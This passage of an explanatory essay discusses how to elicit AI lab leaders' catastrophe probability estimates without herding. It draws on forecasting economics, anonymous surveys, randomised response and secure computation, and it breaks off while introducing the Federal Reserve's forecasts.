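# How to ask AI lab leaders for catastrophe estimates without inviting them to copy one another

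## Why lab leaders' public estimates may follow one another

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a defined disaster by a defined date. People in the industry usually call it p(doom), a term that began among online rationalists and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Lab leaders are the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their estimates get more attention than other people's because these leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else and decide how fast to build the next ones.

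Only a handful of people lead AI labs, and they hear one another's public statements. A leader who gives an estimate in an interview already knows roughly what rivals have said. If leaders shift their stated estimates toward their rivals', five estimates contain less information than they appear to. Economists call this herding, which means stating an estimate closer to the consensus than one's own belief is. The consensus is the average or median of the other respondents' stated estimates. Stating an estimate further from the consensus than one's belief is called exaggeration, or anti-herding. Outsiders cannot observe either directly, because only the speaker knows the belief. They can, however, change the elicitation, the planned procedure for getting people to state their beliefs, and in particular who sees the answers and when.

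### What the leaders have said

The best-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who in September 2025 put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios recalled the remark a year later in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That same week, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave Amodei's estimate of a catastrophic outcome as 10–25% and that of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, as around 20%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) lists Musk at 10–30% and argues that such a number rests on the speaker's reputation and not on any data.

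| Lab leader | Date | Number | Event, as reported | Horizon | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | undated | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none reported | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | undated | up to 20% | human extinction | none reported | Axios |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | above 0% | "doom" | none reported | a video interview |
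| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic co-founder | July 2025 | 0–10% | "doom" | none reported | a podcast |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | above 0% | "doom" | none reported | a podcast |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | May 2011 | 5–50% | "doom" | none reported | a written interview |

Hardly any of these is a proper catastrophe estimate by the definition above. The press versions give no date by which the disaster must happen, and the disaster changes from row to row. "Really, really badly" could cover a permanent dictatorship or an engineered pandemic that most people survive, neither of which is extinction. The choice of disaster can change the estimate a lot, even for one person. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave about 20% for an AI takeover and about 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful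 AI. His number more than doubled with the question, though his beliefs were the same.

Several well-known estimates fall between 10% and 25%, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the leaders were answering different questions. It is also a little odd, since people answering different questions independently would have no particular reason to land in the same range. Perhaps they rounded a vague sense of alarm to a figure that sounded respectable, or perhaps each had an earlier estimate in mind.

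Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern neural networks, is not a lab leader, but he has been unusually open about how other people's opinions shape his public estimate. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* from If Anyone Builds It. He added that he did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and that he got 10–20% after taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew. In 2025, as TechSpot reported, he described himself as "happening to agree with Elon Musk" on a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "take over", and called the figure a wild guess. The Conversation attaches the same 10–20% to a different event, human extinction within three decades.

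### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the posts, which drew more than 110 million views by Axios' count. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, wrote that Coxon was right and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Coxon's timeframe ended around 2030 and Hubinger's around 2036, but a week later Shendruk gave Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's date.

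Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private. If he is right, their public statements differ from what they believe, which is a necessary condition for herding. But the claim comes from one person, who had just quit in protest, and he did not name the people he was describing. Sounding sensible is also not quite the same as sounding like one's rivals.

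The leaders mostly answered without numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reports that both Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's assessment the same day. Herding could explain why three competitors took the same position within hours, but they could also have already agreed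 and spoken up once one of them had gone first. Their shared position was about how fast to develop AI rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, took the opposite view. Nvidia sells the chips on which the labs depend, so he is not a lab leader in the sense used here, though he has as large a commercial stake as any of them. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) reported him on 10 September dismissing the fears as a way for the cybersecurity sector to win business. Ten days later, on television, he said of the world ending in 2030 that "there is a 0% chance", and that people making such claims must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang's 0% and Hubinger's 10% do not necessarily conflict, because someone who expected all the danger to fall between 2031 and 2036 could accept both.

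### Why an honest forecaster might shade

Reputational herding is herding done to look competent or to avoid being wrong alone. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that it can improve a forecaster's reputation even when the audience values accuracy. This is surprising because such an audience ought to reward the most accurate forecast, and the most accurate forecast a person can give is the honest one.

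In their model everybody starts from the same public belief, the prior. Each forecaster then receives a private signal, some noisy evidence that nobody else has. (For a lab leader, think of test results from a model still inside the building.) An honest forecaster combines the two:

honest forecast = prior + w × (signal − prior)

The weight w equals τ/(τ + ν), where τ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the signal and ν is the precision of the prior. It lies between 0 and 1, and gets closer to 1 as the private evidence improves relative to the public evidence. More talented forecasters receive signals closer to the truth, but nobody, including the forecaster, knows how talented a given forecaster is. The audience hears the forecast, later sees the outcome, and revises its opinion of the forecaster.

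To do that, the audience works backwards. It wants to know how good the forecaster's private information was, so it strips the prior out of the forecast, recovers the signal, and checks how close the signal fell to the outcome. It is grading the signal and not the forecast. But the forecaster knows that the signal contains noise, and expects the truth to lie somewhere between signal and prior, at the honest forecast in fact. The signal the forecaster would most like to have had, for reputation's sake, is therefore one equal to the honest forecast. An audience that expects honesty will believe in exactly such a signal if the forecaster applies the weight a second time:

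shaded forecast = prior + w² × (signal − prior)

An example with catastrophe estimates works better in log-odds than in percentages, because a rise of one percentage point doubles a 1% risk but hardly alters a 50% risk. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −2.20. On this scale 50% is zero, and equal steps multiply the odds by equal factors. Suppose the public prior is 10%, the leader's private evidence alone would point to 40%, and w is 0.5.

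| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −2.20 | 10% |
| Private signal | −0.41 | 40% |
| Honest forecast (half the distance) | −1.30 | 21% |
| Shaded forecast (a quarter of the distance) | −1.75 | 15% |

If a leader honestly says 21%, a trusting audience infers a private signal of 40%, which the leader expects will turn out too high. If the leader says 15%, the audience infers a signal of 21%, which is the leader's own best guess. Understating the risk by six points therefore makes the leader seem better informed. Measured in log-odds, the distortion is largest when private and public evidence deserve equal weight, as they do here. With w at 0.9, the honest figure would be 36% and the understated one 32%. The incentive would disappear if the leader had perfect private information or the audience had no prior.

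The example applies the model's arithmetic beyond the cases it was designed for. Ottaviani and Sørensen had in mind quantities like economic growth, where the outcome is a number that one can compare with the signal, whereas a catastrophe either happens or does not. The direction of the incentive is still worth applying here, but the 15% is only an illustration.

This kind of shading also works only if the audience takes the forecast at face value. If listeners learn to read 15% as a shaded 21%, they can again recover the 40% signal, and the leader has a reason to apply the weight a third time and say 12%. If they learn to correct for that too, the next figure is lower still, and the forecasts move towards 10%. No rule that turns exact signals into exact forecasts can last, because the forecaster gains by departing from whatever rule the audience expects.

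In the simplest equilibrium that still conveys information, the forecaster says only "high" when the signal lies above the prior and "low" when it lies below. A leader with a 40% signal and a leader with a 70% signal both say "high", and the audience takes the word to mean the average of everyone who would say it. An earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), states the general result that an expert with a reputation to protect can credibly convey the direction of the information but not its intensity. Forecasts in such an equilibrium are vague but no longer biased towards the prior. Altman's and Hassabis's "above zero" would fit this pattern, but it would also fit someone who has no firm opinion or is following cautious legal advice.

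Researchers have not settled how far real forecasters behave this way. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, reviewed the research on financial analysts and found mixed results. Two studies of earnings forecasts detected exaggeration, while a study of stock recommendations detected herding. Analysts herd more when they are inexperienced, when uncertainty is greater and when the forecast horizon is longer. Lab leaders already have reputations, which suggests less herding, but they are answering a very uncertain, long-range question, which suggests more. In theory, forecasters who privately know that they are good also have a reason to exaggerate, because good information tends to produce bold forecasts, and chief executives of AI companies are typically confident in themselves. Contests that reward only the winner encourage exaggeration too.

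Uncertainty goes with more herding among analysts, but laboratory evidence points the other way. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had reporters give forecasts to evaluators who could check them against the truth. The reporters were more truthful when the state of the world was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, because reporters gain little by moving their forecasts toward a weak prior. We can't tell from this evidence whether deep uncertainty about AI makes its leaders more or less candid.

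### When nobody sees the outcome

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the audience eventually learns what happened. The audience for catastrophe estimates mostly won't, or won't learn it in a way that helps them judge the forecasters. Suppose one leader gives extinction within a decade a 0% chance, another gives it 10%, and the decade passes without extinction. The first leader gave survival a probability of 1 and the second gave it 0.9, so the outcome favours the first only slightly, by ten to nine. If extinction had happened, nobody would be left to credit the second leader. So if outcomes affect the reputations of extinction forecasters at all, they can only hurt those who gave higher estimates. A disaster that left survivors, however, could badly damage the reputation of a leader who had dismissed the risk.

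Forecasters' pull towards the prior is normally limited by the prospect of a later check against the outcome, and it gets stronger when there will be no check. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters who cared only about reputation, and whose audience never saw the truth, would always report the prior to conceal the noise in their information. In the example above, the leader would say 10% whatever the test results were.

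An audience that has no outcome to check estimates against can still compare the leaders with one another. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention that forecasts others make at the same time can serve as evidence about the state of the world. Such comparisons can encourage copying. According to Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, managers worried about their reputations may mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantive private information. In their model, managers decide one after another. Able managers' signals tend to agree because they reflect the same truth, while weak managers' signals are unrelated noise. A second manager who contradicts the first therefore raises the suspicion that one of them is weak. One who copies the first and turns out wrong can at least "share the blame", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture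 slides on the model.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the same model produces herding even without the assumption that able people's signals agree more closely, except in degenerate cases. The worry is therefore more general, though the model still doesn't fit lab leaders exactly. The managers' investments eventually pay off or fail, which gives some evidence of their ability, even if luck also affects the result. When nobody can check a leader's forecast, observers would have only the comparison with peers to judge it by. If they do judge it that way, the order in which leaders speak matters a good deal, and whoever gives the first number has some influence over all the later ones.

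### Four reasons to agree

Even perfect agreement among the leaders' estimates would not show that they were following one another, because such agreement can arise in at least four ways.

Lab leaders may give similar estimates because they have similar evidence. They read the same papers, run similar tests on similar models, and heard about the same incidents in the summer of 2026. Estimates that converge for this reason are honest, and a procedure that made them differ would do harm.

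Lab leaders may learn from one another. A leader who respects a rival's judgement and hears a figure of 25% has some reason to move towards it, and if the leader's belief changes, the later statement is not herding. Hinton's remark shows how hard it can be to tell learning from herding. He is being honest if he believes 10–20% after weighing other people's views, but he is herding if he still believes 50% and says 15% because 50% sounds extreme. He may not be sure himself which he is doing. In either case, anyone who averages his figure with those of the people he consulted is counting some opinions twice.

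The third cause is fear for reputation, the only one of the four that the models above describe. The fourth is the wish to please someone who will act on the estimate, such as an investor or a regulator. Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave it out. Marinovic and colleagues give the standard example of a manager who gains when the market believes the firm has good prospects. Leaders who all depend on the same investors could shade their estimates in the same direction even if they ignored one another.

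With AI it is hard to say which direction that would be. Anthropic was weeks from going public when Hubinger posted his 10% estimate. Some commentators saw it as a blunder, while others, Axios reported, saw it as fear marketing. Alarm might frighten investors or persuade them that the product is powerful. It might also lead to regulation, perhaps of a kind that a large company can tolerate but a small one cannot. Huang's explanation was that the labs want relief from existing laws.

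The five designs address different causes. A survey that withholds names targets reputation and the wish to please, because it is harder to praise or blame people for their answers when their names aren't published. Respondents must trust the survey to protect their identities, though. Nobody can link an anonymous answer to a person, whereas the organiser of a confidential survey knows who gave each answer but doesn't publish the names. In a group this small, a distinctive answer may identify its author either way. Withholding names does not address learning, because respondents have already heard each other's numbers for years.

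If leaders must submit final, sealed answers before seeing anyone else's, they cannot learn from or copy answers given in the same round. This prevents the second manager's strategy in Scharfstein and Stein's model, which is to copy the first manager. It does not prevent shading towards the prior, because Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters do that even though they answer simultaneously. If the organiser will later read out the answers with names, leaders will still fear for their reputations and wish to please when they write their answers.

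Scoring forecasts gives lab leaders a reason to be honest while leaving their other motives in place. Reputation can distort forecasts because the audience judges forecasters afterward by whatever standard it likes. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that honesty would become the best strategy if the audience committed beforehand to judging forecasters by the size of their errors. Such scoring offsets both concern for reputation and the wish to please, but only if leaders care enough about their scores and the question can eventually be settled. Bets create the same incentive with money. However, a betting market shows everyone its current price, so it encourages participants to learn from one another, which sealed answers would prevent, and people who bet on extinction could not collect if it happened.

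If lab leaders report their estimates confidentially to a regulator, investors, journalists and rivals don't see them. This could remove much of the reputational motive and the wish to please those readers. But it strengthens the wish to please the regulator, who is then the only reader and can delay a product.

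## Surveys that withhold names

An organiser could ask every lab leader the same question and publish the answers without names. This design changes the least of the five. If a leader would otherwise have adjusted their answer, the effect of withholding names depends on whose reaction they had in mind.

### Who can still see the answer

Suppose a university group asks eight lab leaders for the probability that AI kills at least a billion people by 2036. If the group prints the names, investors, journalists, rivals and regulators learn who said what. In a confidential survey only the organiser does, so the leaders have less reason to protect their reputations or please investors. But they still have to trust the organiser, which may be easy with a university and harder with a government body or anyone a court could order to hand over the list.

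In an anonymous survey, each leader might draw a login code from a shuffled pile and enter an estimate on a website that keeps no record of visitors. The leaders then don't have to trust the organiser to keep their names secret. But the organiser can't ask a respondent to explain a strange answer, compare it with what the same person said a year earlier, or be sure that the leader entered it rather than an assistant.

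Stock analysts provide some direct evidence that people answer differently when their names are withheld. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* studied analysts whose research Thomson Reuters, a financial data company, began carrying without their names. Their earnings forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate relative to those of analysts who were still named. Lin attributes this to less pressure from their employers, the brokerage houses, to please clients, so this is evidence about the wish to please rather than herding. The effect was stronger for analysts whom readers could not easily identify from other sources, and lab leaders would be very easy to identify.

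### The Philadelphia Fed's survey

Economists have the longest experience with surveys that withhold names. In late 1968, the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began a quarterly survey of professional forecasters of the US economy. More than fifty took part each quarter in the first years, but fewer than twenty did by 1988, and the two organizations stopped running the survey in 1990. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over that year and recruited new forecasters. It is now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

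The respondents are used to giving probabilities of bad but fairly ordinary events. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters put the chance that the economy would shrink that quarter at 13.3% on average, down from 25.1% three months earlier.

The Philadelphia Fed calls its survey anonymous, but by the definitions used here it is confidential. The bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the staff give each panelist an ID number and publish every individual projection under that number. The staff know which name belongs to each number but never reveal it. When a forecaster changes jobs, according to the bank's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers*, the staff judge whether the forecast belongs more to the person or to the firm, and assign the number accordingly. The bank also thanks most of the participants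 by name at the end of each report, leaving out those who prefer not to appear, so readers know roughly who is on the panel but not who made which projection.

*Introducing* (Croushore 1993) gives the bank's reasons for withholding names. An anonymous economist need not fear the consequences of a wrong forecast. She can say what she believes about interest rates even if it contradicts her firm's official position, and can take an extreme view "without feeling pressure to conform to the consensus forecast". A chief executive differs from such an economist because the firm's official view is largely his or her own. Even so, a lab leader may well have approved a public statement that is calmer or more alarming than what he or she privately thinks.

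Croushore also gave the case against anonymity. Some economists think unnamed forecasters may take less care, because they can't claim credit for a good forecast or be held to account for a bad one. The Philadelphia Fed partly addresses this by checking accuracy privately. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters typically stay on its panel if their long-term accuracy is satisfactory. An organiser collecting extinction estimates could not run such a check, and could not tell an estimate that a leader made in thirty seconds from one that took a month.

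### Do unnamed forecasters behave differently?

Some forecasts in named surveys are far from the consensus, which is not what we would expect if publishing names made forecasters herd. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied twenty years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that names its forecasters. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations, which use the forecasts for their own planning, stayed closest to the consensus, while independent forecasters, who gain the most from press attention, strayed furthest.

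Laster and his co-authors think that publicity explains the pattern. Blue Chip's publisher holds a yearly dinner in honour of the most accurate forecaster, while business reporters have good reasons not to embarrass the least accurate. With a prize for being right alone and not much of a penalty for being wrong, a name on a forecast becomes a reason to exaggerate. (Independent forecasters may also just use more unusual methods, which the industry comparison can't exclude.)

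Lab leaders could be tempted either to exaggerate or to copy one another, because a catastrophe estimate of 50% attracts more attention than one of 15% but also invites more ridicule. If an organiser withheld names and the answers moved apart, the leaders might have stopped copying, whereas answers that moved together might mean they had stopped exaggerating. The direction of the change alone would not show whether the survey had worked.

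Lamont (1995), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that as forecasters grew older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. The forecasts came from a Business Week survey that published each forecaster's name. Lamont took the pattern as a sign that reputation was at work, since someone with a secure reputation can risk an unusual forecast. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the study with the Philadelphia data, which withhold names, and got results that contradicted Lamont's. The two surveys also differ in other ways, so the missing names may not be the reason. Stark proposed a more general theory of forecasting, based on a methodological difference between the surveys, that would account for both results.

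Marinovic and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They found more dispersion, meaning more widely spread answers, in the Philadelphia survey than in the Business Economic Outlook, which names its forecasters. A supporter of withholding names may want to conclude that forecasters are more honest, and stay less close to the consensus, when their names are withheld.

Other results from Marinovic and colleagues make that reading harder to accept. They estimated that the named forecasters in Business Week's survey gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have given it 0.13. Those forecasters therefore seem to have exaggerated, although the researchers acknowledge that overconfidence or differing prior beliefs could produce the same figure. If people exaggerate under their own names and are honest without them, unnamed forecasts should be closer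 together than named ones, but they were further apart. The researchers say this result suggests more exaggeration in the unnamed survey and needs more careful investigation.

Forecasters may also not write a separate answer for the Philadelphia Fed. People in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send it the number they have already prepared for publication. A second number is extra work, and a forecaster may worry that the survey's editor, who knows the names, would notice the difference and draw conclusions. When forecasters send the same number, any distortion in the public forecast also appears in the confidential one.

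This second worry would be much stronger for lab leaders. An economist who publishes a growth forecast of 2.5% but confidentially submits 2.2% risks slight embarrassment. If a chief executive tells investors that the chance of catastrophe is 5% but confidentially tells a survey 40%, the survey response could become evidence in a lawsuit.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, likewise conclude that the panelists, out of convenience, send the Philadelphia Fed the same forecasts they give to outlets that name them. They then tested for strategic behaviour by looking at how the forecasters used different kinds of information. A forecaster who wants to stand out should rely too much on private information and too little on information everyone shares, such as last quarter's consensus, which the bank publishes. The forecasters gave that consensus too little weight for all fifteen economic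 variables in the study, and usually overreacted to the rest of their information. The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, which can't attract clients because they stay secret for five years, showed neither pattern.

If Gemmi and Valchev are right, the forecasters' true beliefs are 20–80% less dispersed than their answers. This exaggeration improves the average. Each forecaster gives too much weight to private information, but the errors in that information are unrelated, so averaging forty answers mostly cancels them and keeps what is useful. The errors would cancel less well with eight lab leaders.

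Michael Clements, an econometrician at the University of Reading, applied a standard test to the Philadelphia data in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* (2015). He found that the unnamed forecasters tended to exaggerate their differences, except when forecasting the very near future, when they herded. But in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (2018), he showed that tests of this sort can detect herding or exaggeration where there is none.

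Noise in forecasts can be mistaken for herding or exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster shares everybody's belief that growth will be 2% but, through some quirk of method, submits 3%, then returns to 2% the next quarter when the quirk has gone. One common test, based on how forecasts change, would count the move towards the consensus as herding. Another, which compares forecasts with outcomes, would count the 3% forecast as exaggeration because it was away from the consensus and overshot, though the forecaster neither herded nor exaggerated. Clements found this pattern in the Philadelphia survey, where the first test indicated herding in around 60% of the inflation forecasters and the second indicated exaggeration in about half. A third test, which is robust to this kind of noise, showed little of either.

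Noise could also explain some of what Gemmi and Valchev found. A forecaster who believed the consensus but added a random slip every quarter would miss by the size of the slip, which is also the distance from the consensus. In their test, this forecaster would appear to be ignoring shared information. The Fed staff's cleaner record supports Gemmi and Valchev's interpretation, but a large staff producing a single forecast may make fewer slips. So after more than half a century of data, economists still can't say whether people in the best-known survey that withholds names report what they believe.

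### Asking executives about disasters

The closest precedent for surveying executives rather than professional forecasters is the Bank of England's Systemic Risk Survey. Twice a year, the Bank asks heads of risk management or treasury at several dozen banks, insurers, asset managers and other firms how likely a high-impact event in the UK financial system is, both in the coming year and in the two years after that. They choose from five levels, ranging from very low to very high, and list the risks that worry them most. The Bank publishes the share of respondents who gave each answer, without linking answers to firms.

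Busy people can quickly answer a question whose choices are words like "medium", but nobody can grade the answers afterwards. "Medium" doesn't correspond to any percentage, and two executives with the same beliefs may have different ideas of what counts as high impact. In late 2019 the top worry was British politics, and a few months later a pandemic hit. Perhaps that is a failure, or perhaps executives can be right that the system is fragile while being wrong about what will hit it. We can't tell which from answers given in words. Lab leaders might like this format because vague answers are hard to prove wrong, but that vagueness also makes the answers less useful.

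At a Yale summit in June 2023, the organisers polled 119 chief executives on whether AI could destroy humanity. 42% said it could within five to ten years, and 58% said it never could. AI has advanced since then, and the poll asked only whether this outcome was possible, not how likely it was. An executive who saw a 1% chance and one who saw an 80% chance should both have been among the 42%. The participants the organisers publicly named included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, but no lab leader.

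The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction-level risks. In a February 2026 survey before the meeting, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published results, without names, for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

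This spread is far wider than the 10–25% in which several lab leaders' best-known estimates fall. The respondents disagreed about the question, so the spread may not be due to anonymity alone. One put extinction below 10% and still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others did not count a future as disempowerment if human values went on shaping it. The group had mostly chosen careers in preventing catastrophe, so its median is weak evidence of what AI executives think. One critic also complained that prominent members of the community had circulated memos arguing for particular priorities before the vote. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The 59 respondents may have included lab employees, but without names an outsider can't tell whether any of them was a lab leader.

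The AI Risk Barometer, also from 2026, pairs a probability with a tolerance threshold, the level of risk that somebody is prepared to accept. Asking for a threshold would be a useful addition to a survey of lab leaders. Two leaders can both estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe when one finds that acceptable and the other thinks it a hundred times too high, and the threshold is the number that bears on how fast they should build. Thresholds would also be harder to copy, because leaders have heard one another's catastrophe estimates many times but have heard very few thresholds.

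### Eight famous respondents

The economists in Philadelphia have thirty-odd colleagues to hide among, and most of them are not famous. Suppose instead that eight lab leaders answer a confidential survey and the organiser publishes this list:

1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50%

If a survey listed its estimates without names, readers would probably attribute a 25% answer to Dario Amodei, because he has said 25% in public. He would have to deal with that attribution even if it was wrong. A leader with a well-known public number therefore has a reason to repeat it. If the leader's estimate had since doubled, an honest answer would remove the familiar figure from the published list, and readers would notice that it was missing.

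Code numbers like those in the Philadelphia survey would make things worse. They usefully let researchers follow one person over time, but anyone who recognises one answer can then find all of that person's others. If a code disappeared in the month when a famous chief scientist retired, readers could guess whose it was. Careful matching can identify people even in large groups. One published method identifies the stock analyst behind 55.7% of anonymised forecasts on average, and there are far more stock analysts than lab leaders.

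Publishing only the average hides the individual answers until the group changes. The eight answers above average 16%, so they add up to 128. If a ninth leader joins the next year, the others repeat their answers, and the average rises to 20%, the nine answers add up to 180 and the newcomer must have said 52%. Even if the organiser rounds both averages to whole numbers, as most would, readers can still work out that the newcomer said between about 44% and 60%. The same method works when somebody leaves. It is less reliable if the others also change their answers, but a rival who took part already knows their own answer and has less to guess.

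A newcomer's answer is harder to recover by subtraction from the median. The median of the eight answers is 12.5%, halfway between the middle two. Adding the newcomer's answer of 52% moves it to 15%, as would an answer of 16% or 95%. Readers can tell only that the newcomer answered at least 15%.

Publishing only the median hides most of what people would want to know. The median would still be 12.5% if the three most worried leaders had said 60%, 70% and 90% instead of 20%, 25% and 50%. Readers also can't see how widely the estimates vary, which is the only outward clue to whether the leaders are herding. And next year all the leaders would know the official figure for what lab leaders think, and people tend to copy figures like that.

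### Hiding each answer behind chance

In 1965 the American economist Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way to protect respondents even from the person who collects the answers. He designed it for questions so embarrassing that people lie about them.

Each of the eight leaders spins a spinner in private. Three times in four, on average, it lands on "Is your estimate above 10%?" Otherwise it lands on the opposite question, "Is your estimate 10% or lower?" The leader truthfully answers yes or no without telling anyone which question came up. A "yes" doesn't prove that a leader's estimate is above 10%, because a leader who puts the risk at 1% will also say "yes" a quarter of the time.

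The organiser can't interpret any single answer but knows the odds of the spinner, and can work backwards from the total. If π is the true share of leaders above 10%, the expected share of yeses is:

share of yeses = 0.75 × π + 0.25 × (1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5 × π

Turned round, this gives the estimate:

π = (share of yeses − 0.25) / 0.5

The luck of the spinner averages out over thousands of respondents, but not over eight. Each additional "yes" raises the share of yeses by 12.5 points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles that to 25 points, or two leaders. Four yeses give an estimate of four leaders above 10%, five yeses give six, and six yeses give all eight. Seven yeses give an impossible estimate of 125% of the leaders.

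The standard error, the typical size of the mistake that the spinner introduces, follows from Warner's formula. Here p is the chance of the straight question and n is the number of people:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²) ] = √[ 0.1875 / (8 × 0.25) ] ≈ 0.31

The masking alone produces a standard error of 31 percentage points. There is no sampling error, because the eight leaders are the whole group of interest. If four of them were above 10%, the method would give the right answer about a third of the time. It would report two or six leaders nearly half the time, none or all of them about one time in six, and an impossible number in the remaining few percent of cases.

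A different spinner doesn't help much, because one that makes the results more accurate also gives the leaders less privacy. The middle column below shows how a "yes" from a particular leader would change the belief of an observer who had thought it fifty-fifty that the leader's estimate was above 10%.

| Chance of the straight question | Observer's new probability | Standard error with eight leaders |
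|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 87 points |
| 75% | 75% | 31 points |
| 90% | 90% | 13 points |

At 90%, the result is still rough and most of the protection is gone. Asking each leader several times, with a new spin each time, also weakens the protection. Five rounds at 75% would cut the error to about 14 points, but if a leader said "yes" in all five, the odds would be 243 to 1 that "yes" was their true answer. A nervous leader could also say "no" whatever the spinner shows.

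A survey using the 75% spinner would need 300 respondents to bring the error down to 5 points. Randomised response would therefore suit a survey of a lab's employees quite well, since they have careers to protect and a thousand of them would bring the error below 3 points. It is close to useless for surveying lab leaders, because there are too few of them.

### Adding up without a collector

Secure computation hides each answer from the organiser without adding any noise. The respondents' computers jointly work out a result, such as an average, and nobody sees the numbers that went into it. Employers in Boston have used it to measure the city's gender pay gap without showing anyone their payrolls.

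For example, three leaders might estimate 5%, 20% and 35%. Each leader splits their estimate into three random-looking pieces and sends each piece to a different computer. The pieces add up to the estimate if the thousands are ignored, so a total of 1,020 counts as 20.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A (5%) | 412 | 871 | 722 | 5 |
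| Leader B (20%) | 130 | 655 | 235 | 20 |
| Leader C (35%) | 908 | 44 | 83 | 35 |
| Sum announced, ignoring thousands | 450 | 570 | 40 | 60 |

Computer 1 receives 412, 130 and 908. These pieces reveal nothing about the estimates, because any estimate could have produced any of them. The computer outputs only its column's sum. The three sums add up to 1,060, which counts as 60, so the average is exactly 20%. Recovering one leader's estimate would require that leader's pieces from all three computers. If each leader runs one of the computers, the other two leaders would have to conspire, and they would learn only what they could already get by subtracting their own estimates from the total.

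That subtraction is the weak point for a small group. If Leader A entered 5 and learns that the total is 60, he or she knows that the other two numbers add up to 55. With eight participants, each leader learns less from the total, but the trick with the newcomer works even better than before because the average is now precise. Secure computation hides the inputs, but the published result can still reveal someone's answer. It also can't check that the inputs are honest. A leader can enter the number already given to the press, as the economists in Philadelphia seem to do.

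More elaborate versions of the method can find a median or compare one with a threshold, so the eight leaders could agree to reveal less by publishing only whether their median estimate is above 10%. The public would get an exact yes or no, and a rival would learn almost nothing about any one leader's estimate.

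## How the Federal Reserve withholds and later releases its members' forecasts

An organiser can also withhold names for a few years and then publish them, as the committee that sets US interest rates does with its members' forecasts. Economists can then check how candid the members were when the public couldn't tell whose forecast was whose.

### From dots to names

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks all take part in the Federal Open Market Committee's discussions. Only twelve of the nineteen vote at any one time: the governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other eleven presidents, who take turns. Strictly speaking, only the voters are members, but researchers tend to use the word for all nineteen.

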